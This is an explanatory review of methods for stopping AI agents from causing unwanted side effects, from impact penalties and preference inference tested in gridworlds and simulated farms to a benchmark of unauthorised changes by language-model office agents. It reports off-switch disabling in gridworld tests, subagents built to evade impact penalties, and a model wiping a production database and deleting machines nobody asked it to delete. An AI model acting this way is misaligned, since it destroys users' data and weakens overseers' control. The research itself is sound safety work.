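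Simulating the later effects of each action does not always give the agent the right incentive when the measure compares that action with doing nothing at that step. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. Unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The simulation predicts the broken vase when the agent opens the door, so the measure penalizes the agent then. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore returns to the inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The vase would be intact under that baseline, so the agent has an incentive to close the door.

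That brings back the problem of the vase on the conveyor belt. They suggest rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. Many tasks have no single finishing point. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is unsolved. Alex Turner, who developed the stepwise baseline, told AXRP in 2021 that it could not distinguish the wind from a person reacting to the agent's actions, and that he did not yet have a cleaner way to do so.

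All the inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is a sensible default. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car would count as no impact. On a farm, it's not even clear what doing nothing means. Indonesian rice farmers in the early 1980s sprayed on a schedule, and designers could reasonably have treated that schedule as the default. An agent that followed it would then have scored zero impact, even though the spraying killed the spiders. As Marklund and colleagues point out, researchers on side effects use a baseline to measure change, not to judge how well things are going.

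### Measuring the deviation

One way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. The trouble is that any irreversible act gives the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. After breaking one, it has no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability instead measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach every possible state:

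d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states, x. In a deterministic environment, R(s; x) is γⁿ, where n is the fewest steps from s to x, or zero if there is no route. The discount factor γ makes distant states count for less. If γ is 1 (the undiscounted version), R is 1 for a state the agent can reach and 0 for one it can't. The penalty is then the share of all states that can be reached from the baseline but not from the current state. Because of the maximum with zero, making some states easier to reach does not cancel the loss of others.

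Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. The designers supply auxiliary rewards, extra goals that serve only to test whether an action changes what the agent could still achieve. Turner and colleagues define the penalty for taking action a in state s as

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Relative reachability is close to a special case of this penalty that has one auxiliary reward for reaching each state and penalizes only losses.

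AUP penalises gains as well as losses to discourage an agent from preventing people from switching it off. Doing so would make the agent better able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. But AUP also penalises improvements. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing another job, and the penalty gives it a reason not to use that method. AUP could likewise penalise a farming agent for planting flowers that bring predators back.

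Surprisingly, AUP's auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues explain this by arguing that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. Broken factory equipment, for example, makes many different products harder to produce. An agent that stays able to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will therefore often stay able to pursue the one people meant to give it. Turner told AXRP that he had only this intuition when he wrote the paper, and that he did the research for his next paper partly to find a formal explanation.

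The future-tasks method starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. Instead of subtracting a penalty, Krakovna and colleagues add a reward for remaining able to do a later job:

extra reward = β × D × Σ F(i) × γ^max(nᵢ, nᵢ′)

Each possible job is to reach one particular state, and F(i) is the chance that job i comes next. Job i takes nᵢ steps from the agent's actual state and nᵢ′ steps from the inaction baseline. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. The formula uses the larger of nᵢ and nᵢ′, so the agent earns nothing extra for being able to do a job sooner than it could have from the baseline. It therefore has no reason to save the sushi for later.

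In a world without chance, this gives the same incentives as discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues proved that it gives the agent no reason to interfere. Chance makes this harder. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not stop the visitor that time, and it should not break the vase itself the other nine times. To check this, designers would have to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing and the visitor had behaved in exactly the same way. The researchers do not know how to do that outside a simulation.

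### The penalties on the toy farm

The toy farm has four possible predator levels, and only the lowest, zero, is permanent. The table gives the penalty for each spraying under the stepwise baseline. AUP has a single auxiliary reward, equal to next season's predator level. The figures leave out the division by the second sum. The last two columns use a discount factor of 0.9.

| Spraying | Next level if sprayed | Next level if not | Relative reachability, undiscounted | Relative reachability, discounted | AUP |
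|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.048 | 1.2 |
| Third | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 9.5 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Undiscounted relative reachability scores the first two sprayings 0 because the farmer can still reach every level by resting the field or spraying again. It scores the third 3/4 because that spraying makes three of the four levels permanently unreachable.

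Under AUP, leaving the field alone at the start gives a predator level of 1 in every later season, for a total value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Spraying once and then resting gives a level of 0.5, followed by 1 in every season after that, for a total of 9.5. The difference is 0.5. At the third spraying, the difference is 9.5, because resting has a value of 9.5 and spraying has a value of 0.

An agent that counts only this season's harvest gains one tonne each time it sprays. An undiscounted relative reachability penalty with a weight above 4/3 stops it from making the third spraying, which would drive the predators extinct. But the agent still sprays whenever the predators are at 0.5 and rests the field whenever they are at 0.25, so the predators stay scarce. The harvest alternates between 7 and 5 tonnes, an average of 6, compared with 8 if the agent never sprayed.

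AUP can do better, depending on the weight.

| Weight on the AUP penalty | What the agent does in the long run | Average harvest, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.11 | Sprays every season, and the predators die out | 5 |
| 0.11 to 0.83 | Sprays every other season, with few predators | 6 |
| 0.83 to 2 | Sprays every other season, with more predators | 7.5 |
| Above 2 | Never sprays | 8 |

No weight is too high here because the best policy is to do nothing. This is unusual, since people usually build agents to act.

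These penalties depend on what the designers include in the state description and the auxiliary rewards. If the description recorded only whether predators were present, the third spraying would remove one state of two, and undiscounted relative reachability would give 1/2 instead of 3/4. If the predators affected neither the description nor the auxiliary rewards, both penalties would be zero for every spraying, including the one that wiped out the predators. An auxiliary reward for seed in the barn would not help. An auxiliary reward for future harvests could help, but only if the agent's model linked spraying to those harvests.

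Random goals have the same limitation, because designers can only draw them from the things their description includes. If a goal gives each of the four predator levels a random score, there is a three in four chance that the highest score goes to a level above zero. The third spraying would put that level out of reach, so most of these goals would register the loss. But if the description leaves out predators, designers can't draw any goals that score predator levels.

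Another problem, shown in the fourth row of the table, is that an agent that takes over a farm with no predators left can spray as much as it likes without a penalty. With the inaction baseline, an agent that had destroyed the predators itself would keep receiving a penalty of 3/4 every season, but one that took over the farm after they were gone would still receive none.

### Tests in gridworlds

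Researchers first tested these methods in gridworlds, grids of squares in which an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues used the sushi restaurant, the vase on the conveyor belt, and a room where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box sideways, or take a shorter route and push it into a corner, where it can never be moved again. The researchers scored behaviour from 0 (the fault each grid was designed to expose) to 1 (the best possible result) and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

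In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, because they took the dish, and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. With the vase, the agent using discounted relative reachability scored 0 under the inaction baseline, because it put the vase back, but did well under the stepwise inaction baseline. With the box, agents penalized for being unable to get back to the baseline pushed the box into the corner, since moving it either way was irreversible, while those using relative reachability or attainable utility pushed it sideways.

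The agents used a perfect model, which a real agent would lack, to work out what would happen if they did nothing. The researchers also chose the weight β that gave the best score on a measure that included the side effect. Designers who didn't know about a side effect could not do this. Krakovna and colleagues presented the tests as a bare minimum and said there could be bad incentives they had not considered.

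Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. AUP passed all five tests using 30 random auxiliary rewards. They also changed one part of the design at a time to see what each contributed. With the starting-state baseline, the agent blocked the pallet and disabled the off-switch. With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back. When it was penalized only for losses, it disabled the off-switch. In the crate test, as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough.

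Again, the version that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned from experience without such a model disabled its off-switch, because a one-step comparison did not capture the delayed effect.

The future-tasks experiments also compared exact calculation with a neural-network approximation that needs less computation. The most demanding grids contained two or three boxes, which the agent could trap while collecting coins. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode, except for the sushi restaurant, where it gives the number of times the agent interfered. In this set, the vase stood in the agent's path.

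| Method | Sushi | Vase in the path | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

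The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes, but the approximation still ran and prevented about two thirds of the side effects. This time the researchers set the weight without looking at the side effects. They used the highest value that still let the agent complete its task or, with the approximation, nearly complete it. Designers could set the weight this way in practice.

### AUP in SafeLife

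*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a much harder test than gridworlds, which have a few dozen states and usually a single side effect. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns points for creating or removing patterns of certain colours. Agents trained only to earn these points did their tasks well but tended to cause large side effects.

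*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. Green cells earned no points, and damage to them counted as the side effect. The side effect score was the distance between the final arrangement of green cells and the arrangement that would have developed without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern added roughly 4 to this score.

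The team could not calculate values for random goals over billions of states, so it made an auxiliary reward in three steps:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and collected pictures of the screen.
2. A neural network learned to compress each picture into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward.
3. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of that reward it could collect from different situations.

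It then trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps in most cases, while the team gradually raised the weight on the AUP penalty. The table compares the results with those of an agent with the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
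| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

Remarkably, a single number with no deliberate connection to green cells gave them some protection. But a much simpler penalty, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the start, led to fewer side effects than AUP when the task was to remove red cells or to create patterns among more green cells, though the agent earned less reward in both tasks. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the simple penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing, as we would expect from a starting-state baseline in a world that changes by itself.

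The size of AUP's advantage is uncertain. In the first experiment on the easiest pattern-making task, AUP caused 28 per cent as many side effects as the agent without a penalty. In a second experiment, it caused just over half as many. Results depended on which levels the computer generated. The main experiments also tested agents on the same levels used in training. AUP still caused fewer side effects when every episode used a new level, although side effects generally increased with the number of levels. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, which surprised the team. At high penalty weights, the agent stopped moving.

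The main limitation for hidden dependencies is that the green cells, though missing from the reward, were visible on the screen, and the auxiliary reward came from pictures that included them. The results therefore don't show how AUP would treat a stock that never appeared in the pictures.

### What followed

These papers, published between 2018 and 2020, introduced the methods, which later researchers have adapted. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a similar idea to robots that do one job after another. A robot told to clear a block out of the way may put it exactly where the next block has to go. A planner that includes the expected effort of later jobs puts the block somewhere else, even if that takes slightly more effort now. This protects whatever the robot's own future jobs depend on, provided the designers know roughly what those jobs will be.

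Turner's interest moved from side effects to power. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reprints both AUP papers under that theme. He also proposed penalising an agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal, which would discourage it from taking control of resources or disabling its off-switch. This penalty would do little to protect the spiders in a rice field, since killing them makes the agent less able to grow rice. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applied an AUP-style penalty to language-model agents.

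### The case against impact measures

Some critics doubt that impact measures solve a separate problem. One of them, answering in the online discussion *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, argues that splitting a hard problem in two helps only if the parts are independent. This critic expects impact measures to be part of implementing a solution to alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), but does not think people can work them out separately first.

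Turner has become doubtful for a different reason. He told AXRP that even with a perfect measure, each company would have to choose how much impact to allow. If a low limit reduced what the system could do, competition would push companies to raise it, and a single company raising it too far could cause a disaster. He was more hopeful about modest uses, such as stopping a robot from breaking things while it works.

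The forum post *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* argues that some objections criticise impact penalties for not doing something they were never meant to do. One commenter on the post accepts that low-impact systems currently cannot do very ambitious things, but considers this irrelevant because the main reason to study impact is to understand power and why agents seek it. This is a good defence of the research, but it gives designers no reason to rely on the penalties.

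AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so an agent might also avoid the penalty by building a second agent. *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, a post by Armstrong, argues that in many circumstances the agent could do this without triggering the penalty, and that the second agent could then grow powerful and reshape the world, still without triggering it.

Choosing the weight is difficult even when the agent isn't trying to get around the impact measure. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of weights that are both useful and safe may be very narrow, so a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. On the toy farm the ranges are wide, but somebody would still have to notice that an agent averaging 6 tonnes could average 8.

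A bigger problem is that the size of a change is a poor measure of the harm it does. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It will prefer a reaction that gives off a little poison to one that gives off a lot of oxygen. Weighting the penalty heavily makes the agent shut the plant down, while a lower weight may let it release poison. Farming has the same mismatch, since ploughing a field moves far more matter than spraying it with a chemical that kills its spiders. Designers could choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what people value, but they would then have to list what matters again.

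Lindner and colleagues also point out that in a chaotic world, almost everything an agent does eventually has large effects. Moving about changes the weather a little, and after enough time the world differs in countless details from one in which the agent stood still. If the penalty covers all these differences, the agent can hardly act. If the designers lower the penalty's weight until the agent can act, the penalty may no longer prevent real harm. One proposal is to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent, instead of comparing two particular histories. Lindner and colleagues had not seen anyone put this into practice.

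The more common answer is to describe the world more coarsely, leaving out details such as the movement of the air. This is the approach's weakest point when dependencies are hidden. A useful description of a rice field would have to ignore air currents but keep the midges, even though many rice researchers missed their value to the spiders.

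## Dependencies missing from the agent's own model

Suppose designers give an agent a description of the toy farm that includes the harvest and this season's spraying but leaves out the predators. If the agent sprays at random for many seasons to learn what spraying does, sprayed and unsprayed seasons will start with the same number of predators on average. The agent will therefore estimate that spraying adds one tonne, as the agronomist who sprayed half the field did, and more data will only make it more certain of that estimate.

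If the agent also recorded whether it had sprayed the season before, it would find that spraying lowers the next season's harvest by 2 to 3 tonnes as long as the predators survive. It could then learn to spray less without a variable for spiders. But this works only because the harm reaches the measured harvest within a season. A loss that fell on a neighbour, or took fifty years to appear, would not show up in its data.

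In their 2020 survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish observing a side effect from recognising it as one. A robot may detect the scratch it left on a wall but have no information that anybody minds. They also point out that most remedies rely heavily on the agent's description of the world, which often covers only what its task needs. A more capable agent might revise that description itself, which could add the spiders, but Lindner and colleagues warn that designers would then lose control over how much detail it contains.

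### Asking people what may change

One remedy is for the agent to ask before making changes. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those it isn't sure about. The agent treats that last group as forbidden until a person says otherwise.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes involve opening a door, and some also involve moving a box that may hold something fragile. The robot works in four steps:

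1. It plans the best route as if it could change every unknown feature, and notes which ones that route changes.
2. It forbids different combinations of those features and plans again, adding any new features that the new routes change, until no more appear.
3. It chooses a few of these features to ask about. For each possible question, it works out how much better another question could have turned out in the worst case, and picks the question for which that regret is smallest.
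4. It follows the best route that changes only what the person has allowed.

The robot never asks about one of the boxes, because no route worth taking would move it. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a small grid with ten carpets. It matched an exhaustive search for the best question and took much less time. A simpler method often did as well when the robot could ask about only one or two carpets. In a follow-up paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh look for the fewest questions needed to either find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

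If an agent on Java had represented "natural enemies" as a single feature, it would have had to ask before the first spraying. An agriculture official in 1980 would probably have told it to go ahead.

If the description instead listed each of the 493 species of predators and parasitoids that Settle's team found, permission to harm four of them would not allow a spray that kills hundreds. But the agent could hardly plough or flood the field either, because that would also harm species it had no permission to harm. The test grids always contained one route with no carpets, whereas there is no obvious way to farm without harming any of the listed species.

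Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete model of its world and is uncertain only about what the person minds. An agent whose model has no feature for natural enemies could not ask about them.

### Reading preferences from the state of the world

An agent may not need to ask people what they care about if their past behaviour already shows it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking round it.

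Their algorithm considers the different reward functions a person might have had. For each, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would end in the state the robot now observes. It then picks the reward function that makes this state most likely:

θ* = the value of θ that maximises p(s₀ | θ)

Here s₀ is the state when the robot starts, and θ is the set of weights the person puts on features such as broken vases. The robot adds the inferred reward to the reward for its task.

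Suppose somebody has crossed the room ten times, and that a person who did not care about the vase would have had an even chance of breaking it on each crossing. The vase would then have survived all ten crossings with a probability of 1 in 1,024. A careful person would almost certainly have left it intact, so the unbroken vase is strong evidence that the person cared about it.

The researchers compared the algorithm with two impact penalties in small simulated worlds. The table gives whether each agent did what the person wanted.

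| Task | Task reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase in the path | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples, with no instruction to | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the train in batteries, as instructed | Yes | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Yes |
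| Keep the train in batteries, with no instruction to | No | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase the person never passed | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row shows the weakness. The person had no reason to go near that vase, so the unbroken vase was not evidence that they had taken care to avoid it, and the robot walked over it. The robot did avoid the vase when the researchers withheld the person's starting point, because the algorithm then considered routes on which the vase would have been in the person's way.

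In a village that has never had insecticide, spiders survive whether the farmers value them or have never thought about them, just as a vase stays intact if nobody walks past it. Their survival would be evidence that the farmers value them only if the farmers could easily have sprayed and chose not to. Even then, they might have decided against it because of the price of insecticide.

A heavily sprayed field would be more misleading. In the battery task, one of the two batteries was gone and the train was running, so the algorithm inferred that the person wanted a running train and did not want to keep batteries. It could similarly infer from a field with plenty of rice and few spiders that farmers wanted rice and were content to use up the spiders.

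Shah and colleagues recognise that their algorithm would not infer that people want oxygen in the air, because the oxygen is there despite what people do. They consider this a minor limitation for household robots, but one that could become important for more capable systems. Their method also requires designers to choose the features by hand and to tell the robot how the world works, so it does not add any feature the designers leave out.

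### Learning a penalty from feedback

People can also correct an agent once it is at work. The agent described by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, starts with no knowledge of its side effects and learns in three steps:

1. It collects feedback on its actions, from a person or by exploring.
2. It trains a statistical model on that feedback to predict the penalty in situations that nobody has judged.
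3. It plans again, putting its task first and reducing the predicted penalty as far as a set allowance permits.

The allowance, which the researchers call slack, is how much worse the agent may do at its task. If the shortest route takes 20 steps and the shortest harmless one takes 23, a slack of 3 steps lets the agent avoid the harm completely.

The tests used a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it and a car that splashes pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. The agent needed the least feedback when a person watched it and corrected each bad action, but that takes constant supervision. It also learned well when a person approved or rejected randomly chosen actions and objected to every harm. When the person objected only to severe harm, the agent did not learn about mild harm. Demonstrations of the right way to do the task were less reliable, because they gave no information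 about places the demonstrator never went.

The researchers then removed the relevant features from the agent's description, so that the robot recorded only whether it was pushing the box, not what kind of floor it was on. The same action in the same apparent situation now only sometimes brought a penalty, and the robot became worse at avoiding harm. For example, if a rug with a penalty of 10 covered three squares in ten, the best single prediction would be a penalty of 3 everywhere, which gives the robot no reason to go round the rug.

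Even so, this remedy could protect something the agent has no variable for, as long as the penalty depends on something the agent does record. For example, an entomologist could penalise every spraying in the first 40 days after transplanting, and an agent that recorded only the date and its own actions could learn not to spray then. This rule would be cruder than one based on spider counts, because it would also prevent the occasional early spraying that a crop needed.

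Finding someone who knows what to penalise is difficult. Indonesia's field workers gave farmers regular feedback, but for years they advised spraying. A supervisor who doesn't know that spiders eat the pests will see pests die after a spraying and approve.

The method is also limited to side effects that appear immediately after an action, or to series of actions whose total penalty can be split between the steps. But the damage from spraying appears weeks or seasons later, and the harm from each spraying depends on the ones before it.

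For harms like these, the researchers propose environment shaping, which changes the agent's surroundings and leaves the agent as it is. The agent shows a person some examples of how it plans to do the task. The person tries out changes, such as removing the rug, and keeps the one that reduces harm most after allowing for its cost, provided the agent can still do the task. Suharto's insecticide ban worked similarly. It protected spiders without farmers having to understand planthoppers, though someone had to explain to Suharto why the spiders mattered.

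### Learning which actions are hard to undo

The fourth remedy needs no person to identify the harm. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) use the order of events to estimate whether a change can be reversed. For example, an agent's records will only ever show a vase broken after it was intact. If two situations nearly always occur in the same order, the step between them is probably hard to reverse.

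The agent takes pairs of observations recorded no more than a set number of steps apart, shuffles each pair, and trains a neural network to predict which observation came first. When the network is very confident about the order, the agent treats the change between the two observations as irreversible. It can subtract a penalty from its reward for such changes, or reject an action that would cause one and choose another.

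The researchers also proved that, for an agent that keeps behaving the same way, the estimated chance of getting back is at least half the true chance. If a perfectly trained network estimates a 5 per cent chance, the true chance is at most 10 per cent.

In one test, an agent had to cross a lawn whose grass turned brown wherever it stepped. After learning from the records of an agent that had moved at random, it kept to the stone path and spoiled no grass, even while learning the task, but it learned more slowly than an ordinary agent. In another test, based on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a penalty for irreversible moves helped an agent solve all 1,000 levels. Its estimates of whether a move could be undone were accurate even for pushes that took at least 17 moves to undo.

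On the toy farm, an agent that recorded predator levels could learn from other farms' records that predators never return to a field that has lost them all. Those records would have to include farms that had already lost their predators, just as the lawn records included spoiled grass. Like an agent with an undiscounted relative reachability penalty, the agent would then reject the third spraying but probably allow the first two, so the predators could remain scarce.

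If the description left predators out, the harvest might still provide a clue, because the yield of an unsprayed field never returns to 8 tonnes once it has fallen to 4. But better seed could hide that pattern, as it hid the loss of topsoil in the Corn Belt.

Slow losses are hard to find because the observations can only be so far apart. Soil that loses half a per cent of its carbon a year looks much the same from one season to the next, so the network could do little better than chance at telling which sample came first. Crops cause the opposite problem because a rice plant only gets older. A network given the crop's stage of growth could put any two days of a season in order, and might then treat everything a farmer does as irreversible. Designers would have to hide the crop's age and the date while leaving in whatever reveals the damage.

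*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for this short horizon and for applying a single threshold to every situation. It replaces the network's prediction of order with a running estimate of reversibility over an adjustable number of steps, and adds a way for the agent to roll back a mistake. Rolling back is easy in a simulation but impossible in a field that has lost its spiders. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests agents that must learn without anyone resetting their surroundings, which is closer to a farmer's situation.

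### What simulated farms contain

Researchers usually train farming agents in simulators, because a real season takes months. If the simulator's designers left out a dependency, the agent cannot learn about it there.

FarmGym is one of the more ecological simulators. Designers can build a farm from components such as plants, soil, weeds, pests, birds and fertiliser, and add their own. In one of its ready-made games, the agent grows beans on a single plot for up to a year in the climate of Lille. Each day it can water, sow, harvest, weed, spread fertiliser, herbicide or pesticide, or do nothing. The FarmGym code gives the agent 17 observations, including whether pollinators are present and an index of the health of life in the soil. The game's documentation also lists pest numbers, but the code omits them. None of the 17 observations represents the predators of pests.

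The reward is the weight of beans harvested, in grams, minus 2 for every day on which the soil-life index is below 10 per cent. This penalty is a rare case of designers putting a hidden dependency into the reward. But the index can fall from 100 to 10 without a penalty, and two more grams of beans offset each day below that. Since the game ends within a year, the agent also has no reason to leave healthy soil for the next crop.

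Among other simulators, WOFOSTGym covers more crops, and CyclesGym lets an agent plan over many years, long enough for slow changes in the soil to affect later harvests. Both model how crops use water and nutrients but leave out pollinators and predators.

The reward can also include damage that falls on other people. Yang (2026), in *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection*, trained an agent to water and fertilise simulated maize with the reward

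0.158 × yield − 0.79 × nitrogen − 1.1 × water − w × nitrate leached

The first three numbers are prices in dollars, so a kilogram of nitrogen must add at least five kilograms of maize to pay for itself, before any charge for nitrate that escapes into the water. The weight w sets that charge, which makes the agent account for a cost that would otherwise fall on people downstream, such as fishing crews. In Florida conditions, the agent harvested 12,449 kilograms per hectare, compared with 11,481 for the best earlier method.

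Yang also tested which measurement errors reduced the economic return most. Temperature errors of 2°C cut it by 11.9 per cent, while small errors in soil moisture cut it by less than 1 per cent. A farmer could use such a ranking to decide which instruments to buy. But the ranking can include only the 25 variables in the simulation, which cover the weather, soil, crop and past management but not insects.

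In most of this work, the agent receives its measurements without penalty. *To Measure or Not* (Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis, 2025) penalizes an agent for measuring while it decides each week how much nitrogen to give Dutch winter wheat. The penalties are expressed in kilograms of wheat per hectare.

| Measurement | Price |
|---|---|
| Soil moisture | 5 |
| Leaf area | 5 |
| Nitrogen in the soil | 20 |
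| Nitrogen taken up by the crop | 20 |
| Weight of the crop above ground | 25 |

Taking all five measurements every week for 20 weeks would cost 1,500 kilograms of wheat per hectare. The agent learned to measure at the important stages of the crop's growth. It did better than standard practice at realistic prices, but its results got worse as prices rose. Baja and colleagues assumed no pests or diseases, so counting spiders would not have helped the agent.

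Adding pests would not necessarily make the agent count spiders. A count is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. On the toy farm, an agent that maximises this season's harvest always sprays, so it has no use for a count. A patient farmer who takes over a field does, because she should spray if no predators are left but not if some survive.

Optimisation can also reduce harm. AgGym simulates the spread of pests and diseases within a field. In one field, spraying only 4.22 per cent of the area avoided yield loss. Spraying this precisely, instead of on a fixed schedule as in Indonesia, would spare many predators even if the agent's model left predators out. An agent that pays for insecticide has a reason to spray precisely, though Indonesia's pesticide subsidy would have removed much of that reason.

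### Small harms that add up

The penalty in the bean game applies only once soil life is nearly gone. If each dose of pesticide destroyed 1 per cent (an invented figure) of the remaining soil life and none grew back, the index after n doses would be 100 × 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 10 at the 230th dose. The first 229 doses would incur no penalty, although together they would destroy about 90 per cent of the soil life.

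Lowering the threshold helps only if somebody can detect the small harms. Suppose harvests vary by about 10 per cent from field to field, and a treatment reduces them by 1 per cent. Researchers would need nearly 1,600 treated fields and as many untreated ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the reduction at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A supervisor watching one field could not see the difference, so would have no reason to object to any single treatment.

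With several agents, even an accurate penalty can miss the harm. Suppose three agents run neighbouring farms that share one population of predators. The predators die out if two or more agents spray, and all three do. Under an inaction baseline, each agent has an impact of zero, because the other two would have wiped out the predators anyway. The three penalties add up to zero, even though the predators would have survived if nobody had sprayed.

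Redundancy makes such cases more likely, because a service can absorb many losses before it fails. Saisubramanian and colleagues noted in their survey that research had dealt with the side effects of one agent at a time, and that with several agents, designers would need a way to work out which one had caused the harm. No single agent caused the harm in the example of the three farms, so a penalty would have to compare the result with a world in which all three had held back, and divide the loss between them.

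## Side effects of language-model agents in office and coding work

A language-model agent is a program in which an AI model such as Claude or GPT reads a request in ordinary English and carries it out with software tools, for example by sending an email, moving a meeting, editing a file or running a command. Users state their goal in a sentence or two and rarely mention what should stay as it is. Benchmarks for these agents, which are sets of standard tasks with a fixed scoring method, check for changes that nobody asked for rather than using the reachability and AUP penalties.

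People have already lost live data to such changes. In July 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the developer Bruno Lemos reported that it had wiped his entire production database, the data behind a running product. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, describes a screenshot of the model's explanation that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together. They often empty a database first, which is harmless on a practice copy. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that another user asked the same model to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a shared server. The model could not find machines with those names, so it deleted three others without asking.

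OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for accidental data destruction before releasing it. In the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies it, OpenAI warned that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intent more often than GPT-5.5, "though absolute rates remain low" (quoted by NoCode.tech). We can't tell from a few reported accidents how low those rates are, or what raises them.

### Checking every change against a list

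*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), published in October, introduced SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 office tasks. Each task works as follows:

1. The designers fill a small inbox, a calendar and a list of support tickets, and write down which changes the request permits.
2. The agent receives the request and uses its tools until it gives a final answer or reaches 16 steps.
3. A program replays the agent's changes on a copy of the starting data, to see whether they achieved the goal.
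4. The program flags every change that is not on the list.

As its one allowance for bookkeeping, the list lets an agent mark an email as read if it has also replied to it, forwarded it or otherwise dealt with it. This method needs no baseline and no measure of how much the world has changed. It also gives the agent no reason to offset one change with another, because undoing a change counts as a second unauthorised change.

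In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software fault, and the list permits only that reply. Four of the 11 models also added a comment to an internal ticket about the fault, and the program flagged the comment. Many managers would welcome such a comment, so the list is strict. Three people from outside the team judged 106 changes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78, agreeing with the program on 72 and allowing six changes that it had flagged.

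The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each attempted every task once. They achieved the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent. Of the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorised change.

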